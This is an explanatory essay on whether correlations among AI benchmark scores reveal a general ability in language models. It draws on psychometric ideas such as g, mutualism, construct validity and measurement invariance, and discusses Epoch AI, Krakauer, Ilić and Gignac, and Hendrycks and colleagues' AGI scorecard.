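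In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out independent and strengthen one another as a child develops. A larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading teaches new words. In a simplified version with two abilities, each settles at its own starting strength plus half the level of the other. A child with starting strengths of 6 and 0 ends up at 8 and 4, because 8 = 6 + 4 ÷ 2 and 4 = 0 + 8 ÷ 2. If the starting strengths are independent and vary equally across children, the final levels correlate at 0.8. Language models could develop similarly if learning programming helped them learn mathematics and vice versa.

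All three accounts can explain the same correlation, so the correlation alone can't show which is right. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) also cites the psychologist Arthur Jensen's warning that g describes differences between people, not a mental process, so nobody could find it by studying one person.

Testing the same person many times gives somewhat better evidence about causes. In an experiment that Gignac and Szodorai describe, 101 people took nine tests on 100 occasions over six months. Each person's scores on different tests tended to rise and fall together from one occasion to the next, though these correlations were weaker than the correlations between people. In a comparable analysis, Boglioni and colleagues computed correlations within single models during fine-tuning. These correlations followed no steady pattern, but they left out the progress that all the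 tests shared.

### Correlated scores from a developer's budget

Suppose developers train separately for each benchmark, and nothing a model learns for one benchmark helps with another. Some developers have more money than others, and they spend more on every benchmark. Each score is then a sum of two parts:

score = developer's total investment + part specific to the benchmark

Let investment have a variance of 4 across developers, and let each specific part be independent with a variance of 1. Every score then has a variance of 5. Any two benchmarks have only the investment in common, so their covariance is 4:

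correlation = 4 ÷ √(5 × 5) = 0.8

With five benchmarks, the correlation matrix is the same as in the previous section, so the first component again accounts for 84% of the variance. The models have no shared ability that makes them good at everything, but a factor analysis would still find one strong factor. That factor would be real, and it would measure the developer's budget.

Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" world, where models have many unrelated abilities and developers work on each separately because customers want all of them. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. AlphaGo, which played Go better than any person and could do nothing else, fits the contingent world. Early language models fit the deep world better, since training on ordinary web text let them overtake specialised systems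 on many language tasks.

The difference matters for forecasts. In a contingent world, developers have to pay for every gain on every benchmark, so progress stays broad only as long as the funding continues. In a deep world, work on one task also improves performance on others that nobody planned for.

Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data, to see whether its scores correlate with general capability. In the small model above, a benchmark that no developer trained for would have a correlation of 0 with the others if none of the benefit of the investment carried over to it, 0.4 if a quarter did, 0.63 if half did, and 0.8 if all of it did. The correlation falls more slowly than the benefit, so testers should also measure how many points models gain on the new benchmark.

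Such a test would need many models. With 20 models, a measured correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.21 to 0.82, a range that includes both a quarter of the benefit and all of it. The scores must also vary. ARC-AGI-3 was unusual when it appeared, but all the leading models that ARC Prize tested scored below 1%, so their scores varied too little to show much correlation with anything.

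Epoch AI raises two further difficulties. Outsiders do not know what models were trained on, so they cannot tell which benchmarks are unusual for those models. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly may also attract more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmarks. Even a high correlation would be evidence only against a purely contingent world. It would not show whether the cause was one ability, many small ones, or abilities that had strengthened one another.

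Epoch AI thinks the evidence so far slightly favours the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, but its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training environments may be stronger evidence, since they would need these environments less if skills transferred freely between tasks. But developers might buy them even if the training generalises well.

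Krakauer adds other possible causes, including overlapping training data and the tendency of later models to be better at everything. After Krakauer removed the trend over time from the scores of 19 models, all ten correlations between five benchmarks remained positive, though their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71, so the trend does not fully explain them. The budget explanation remains possible, because developers with different budgets release models at the same time.

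Krakauer also looked for lasting structure beyond the general factor. When he subtracted the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations became negative, and the average was −0.24. In a version with four benchmarks, four of the six pairs had negative correlations in two successive periods, which Krakauer interprets as a genuine trade-off between abilities.

The subtraction itself can explain most of this. The first component gave the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to about zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. This forces the average correlation to about −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25, whether or not the abilities compete. Particular pairs may still be informative. For example, MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (science questions) remained positively correlated at 0.59.

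### Achievement and intelligence

Even if models share something that helps on every benchmark, it might not be intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through perception and thought or through computation. Achievement is what someone has attained in a particular field through teaching or practice, and expertise is an exceptionally high level of achievement. Dense coverage in the training data can produce achievement, but intelligence in this sense requires adapting to new tasks.

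They support the distinction with studies of practice in people. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Two students who practised for roughly 250 hours reached 68 and 82 digits, but such training has little effect on other abilities. In a later study, practising with digits did not even improve memory for letters.

Practice also raises scores on Raven's matrices. In one study, people took the advanced version three times, about 45 days apart, and solved on average two more of its 36 puzzles at each retest. Other researchers attributed such gains to familiarity with the test and better strategies rather than to better reasoning. Publishers therefore restrict access to intelligence tests. AI researchers, by contrast, have often trained systems on large numbers of Raven-type puzzles before testing them on more.

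Gignac and Szodorai concluded in April 2024 that the evidence for artificial achievement was much stronger than the evidence for artificial intelligence. They wrote before the first reasoning models, and later models could still meet their criterion. GPT-6 Astra's wins in private ARC-AGI-3 games come closer to success on a novel task than any result they had, though the model may have practised on similar games. Their definition is also hard to apply because it requires knowing what is novel to a model.

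Some researchers use "artificial general intelligence" to mean the general factor, which is the variation that AI systems' scores share across varied tests. Most people use the term for a level of ability. Dogs have a general factor too, so having one doesn't require a high level of ability. A group of weak models could show a stronger general factor than a group of excellent ones, so the size of the factor doesn't measure how capable the models are.

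Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability", leaving open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. They cited a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in which experts would write a new set of intelligence tests. At the easier level, developers could add data and programs after learning what the tests contained. At the harder level, the system would have to rely on what it already had. Ilić and Gignac think that language models have met the harder condition to some extent, because developers know they should not train on test items. But the duplicates in Olmo 3's training data show that test items can still end up there.

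### Whether a test measures the same thing in people and models

In psychology, a construct is an attribute, such as intelligence or anxiety, that researchers can only infer from behaviour. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the construct it is supposed to measure. Kearns points out that users want to know whether a model can do mathematics and rarely care about its score on a particular mathematics benchmark. A benchmark is useful to them only as far as its scores reflect that ability.

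Ilić and Gignac classed HellaSwag and the GSM8K word problems as tests of fluid reasoning, but a model may need only practised skill to solve them, even if a person needs fluid reasoning. In one HellaSwag item, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, and the correct continuation is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. A person may have to reason about an unfamiliar scene, but a base model is pretrained entirely on predicting how texts continue. GSM8K has a similar problem, because developers can train models on hundreds of thousands of school word problems.

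Ilić and Gignac's correlations support this doubt. They classed HellaSwag, GSM8K and another set of mathematics problems as tests of fluid reasoning. If the three tests measured the same ability, their scores should correlate especially strongly with each other. But HellaSwag correlated at 0.58 with GSM8K and 0.45 with the other mathematics set, compared with 0.95 with WinoGrande, which they classed as a reading test.

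The three supposed fluid reasoning tests correlated at 0.55 on average, less than the 0.73 average for all pairs of tests. One of them had only 51 questions and was less reliable than most, but correcting for reliability raises their average correlation only to about 0.61. HellaSwag appears to have more in common with tests of language and knowledge.

Comparing two groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that a score reflects the same thing in both. In the simplest case, a score depends on ability like this:

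score = starting level + loading × ability + remainder

The starting level is the score expected at an ability of zero. A fair comparison of two groups' average ability requires the same starting level and the same loading in both groups. Otherwise, people or models with equal ability can get different scores.

The two puzzle models that score 80 may break this rule. Suppose the loading is 6 for both. The model with ten practice puzzles has a starting level of 20 and an ability of 10, so it scores 20 + 6 × 10 = 80. The heavily drilled model has a starting level of 50 and an ability of 5, so it scores 50 + 6 × 5 = 80. Anyone who assumed the same starting level would wrongly conclude that the models were equally able.

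Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had an advantage on MMLU, which disappeared when they gave older and newer models equal practice. This looks like a real case of different starting levels. Invariance can therefore fail between two groups of models, and models differ from people much more than these groups differ from each other.

### Separating ability from model size

Kearns argues that standard factor analysis omits model size, which predicts a model's scores on almost everything. Psychologists never had to consider such a variable because people have no comparable design setting. A general factor extracted from model scores can therefore be a proxy for the number of parameters. Methods that instead predict scores from size ignore measurement error and fit accidental features of the benchmarks.

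Kearns combined the two approaches in a model where a language model's size influences several capabilities, the capabilities influence the scores, and each score also contains some error. On the reasoning tasks in BBH, this model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. Its capability estimates also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than the size-based methods did.

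The disappearance of the dominant factor does not prove that models lack a general ability, because larger models might be more able in general. Suppose a researcher tested children aged five to fifteen and removed the effect of age from their scores. Much of the general factor would vanish, even though fifteen-year-olds are better than five-year-olds at most mental tasks. Removing the effect of size likewise removes any general ability that comes with size.

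Model size also explains only part of the factor that Ilić and Gignac found. The factor's correlation with the number of parameters was 0.54, so parameters accounted for about 29% of its variation in a linear fit. The true share is probably higher because the relationship was curved, with the steepest gains below 10 billion parameters. Even so, models of equal size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data.

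### Human ability categories as a scorecard

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they scored models on ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities, with a maximum of 10 points for each. The table shows the results.

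| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

On-the-spot reasoning is close to fluid reasoning. It includes only one point for "adaptation", so a model could lack this ability entirely and still score 99%. Hendrycks and colleagues test adaptation with a card-sorting game in which the player must infer the rule from being told only whether each choice was right. GPT-5 did not get that point, but this result is probably out of date, because later models win ARC-AGI-3 games that also require them to infer unstated rules from what happens.

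The total depends heavily on how the abilities are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequate performance in every area and recalculates the scores with different kinds of average. For GPT-5, the ordinary average of the ten abilities is 57%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, is 0% because the model scored 0% for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings are reasonable and recommend reporting the whole profile of scores, giving the example of a system that scores 90% overall but has a kind of amnesia.

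*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the idea that AI advances along a line from narrow ability to human level and beyond. A single percentage encourages this idea. The paper builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's description of "savant" systems, which are far better than people at some things and far worse at others.

A more basic objection is that psychologists derived the categories from differences between people, and models may not differ along the same lines. Ilić and Gignac tried to fit four of these abilities to model scores and got impossible results. The ten categories can still serve as a checklist of things an educated adult can do, but a low score in one does not necessarily mean that the model lacks a distinct ability of that kind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory, which psychologists developed without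 AI in mind, from later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests for AI. It recommends disclosing those decisions.

Researchers also disagree about which categories of human ability suit machines. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, consider reasoning and comprehension meaningful for AI, but not working memory or processing speed. These last two make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score. Gignac and Szodorai would include both. They compare the amount of text a model can consider at once to human short-term memory, and suggest that testing this capacity would measure something other than achievement.

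Models can also pass a test in ways that most people do not. A model that cannot store new memories can reread a huge record of past work each time, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search for them. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide weaknesses and break down on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. How the model gets the answer matters to anyone who wants to infer an ability from the score, though it may not matter to a user.

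To guard against training on test material, Hendrycks and colleagues define tasks in general terms instead of relying on fixed datasets, and advise testers to rephrase questions or write similar ones. Training on many questions of the same kind can still raise the scores, so in most categories we cannot tell from the scorecard whether a model has adapted or is using practised skill.

### Evidence that could favour a shared ability

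Measures of general intelligence in humans are useful largely because they predict outcomes outside the tests, including school results and income. Gignac and Szodorai would like similar evidence for AI, such as contributions to science or productivity, but admit that suitable measures are hard to define. It is easier to study whether a general factor in AI predicts scores on new benchmarks.

However, successful prediction is evidence for a shared ability only when developers have not prepared for the new test. In the example of the developers' budgets, which assumes no shared ability, the average of 11 benchmarks would explain about 78% of the variance in a twelfth that developers had also trained for. Zhu found a similar figure, 77%, with 11 real benchmarks.

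Zhou and colleagues predict whether a model will answer a given question correctly without using factor analysis. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. The researchers used the results of 15 models on these questions to build an ability profile for each model. In a simplified example with four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

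Predictions based on the ratings were better than standard methods' predictions, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. This suggests that the scales capture something that carries over between tests. But the tasks were new to the prediction method and not necessarily to the models, so practised skill could also carry over. Zhou and colleagues included a scale for how unusual a question is, to account for some of the models' familiarity with the tasks.

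The models' score profiles are also evidence against a single ability. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training to reason at length improved logic and mathematics as well as the understanding of other people's thoughts. If one ability governed everything, increasing size and training for reasoning should have raised all the scores in roughly the same pattern.

Experiments that change one thing and measure the rest give better evidence than correlations. Gignac and Szodorai point out that researchers can manipulate AI systems in ways they cannot manipulate people, for example by changing how efficiently a system processes information and measuring how the correlations between its abilities change. Researchers can also train a copy of a model for one benchmark and test it on another that nobody has targeted, and the four explanations predict different results.

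| Cause of the general factor | Effect on the untargeted benchmark |
|---|---|
| Developer's budget | None |
| One shared ability | A gain, if the training raised that ability |
| Overlapping small abilities | A gain that depends on how many practised abilities it needs |
| Abilities that strengthen one another | A gain that grows as training on other material continues |

In the transfer experiments with reinforcement learning, training on mathematics helped with programming but not with law or medicine. This pattern best fits overlapping abilities, but it does not rule out a general ability. Practice at remembering digits does not make people better at remembering letters, yet people's scores across different tests still show a general factor. Narrow training may improve only the part of a score specific to one test and leave a shared ability unchanged.

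Changes that do not target any benchmark are more informative. Zhang and colleagues found that base models' ranking at predicting new text agreed well with their benchmark rankings after equal practice. Models that were better at predicting text therefore tended to do better on many other tasks, as we would expect if these tasks draw on a shared ability. But the models that predict text best have usually trained on more text, which also covers more of what the benchmarks test.
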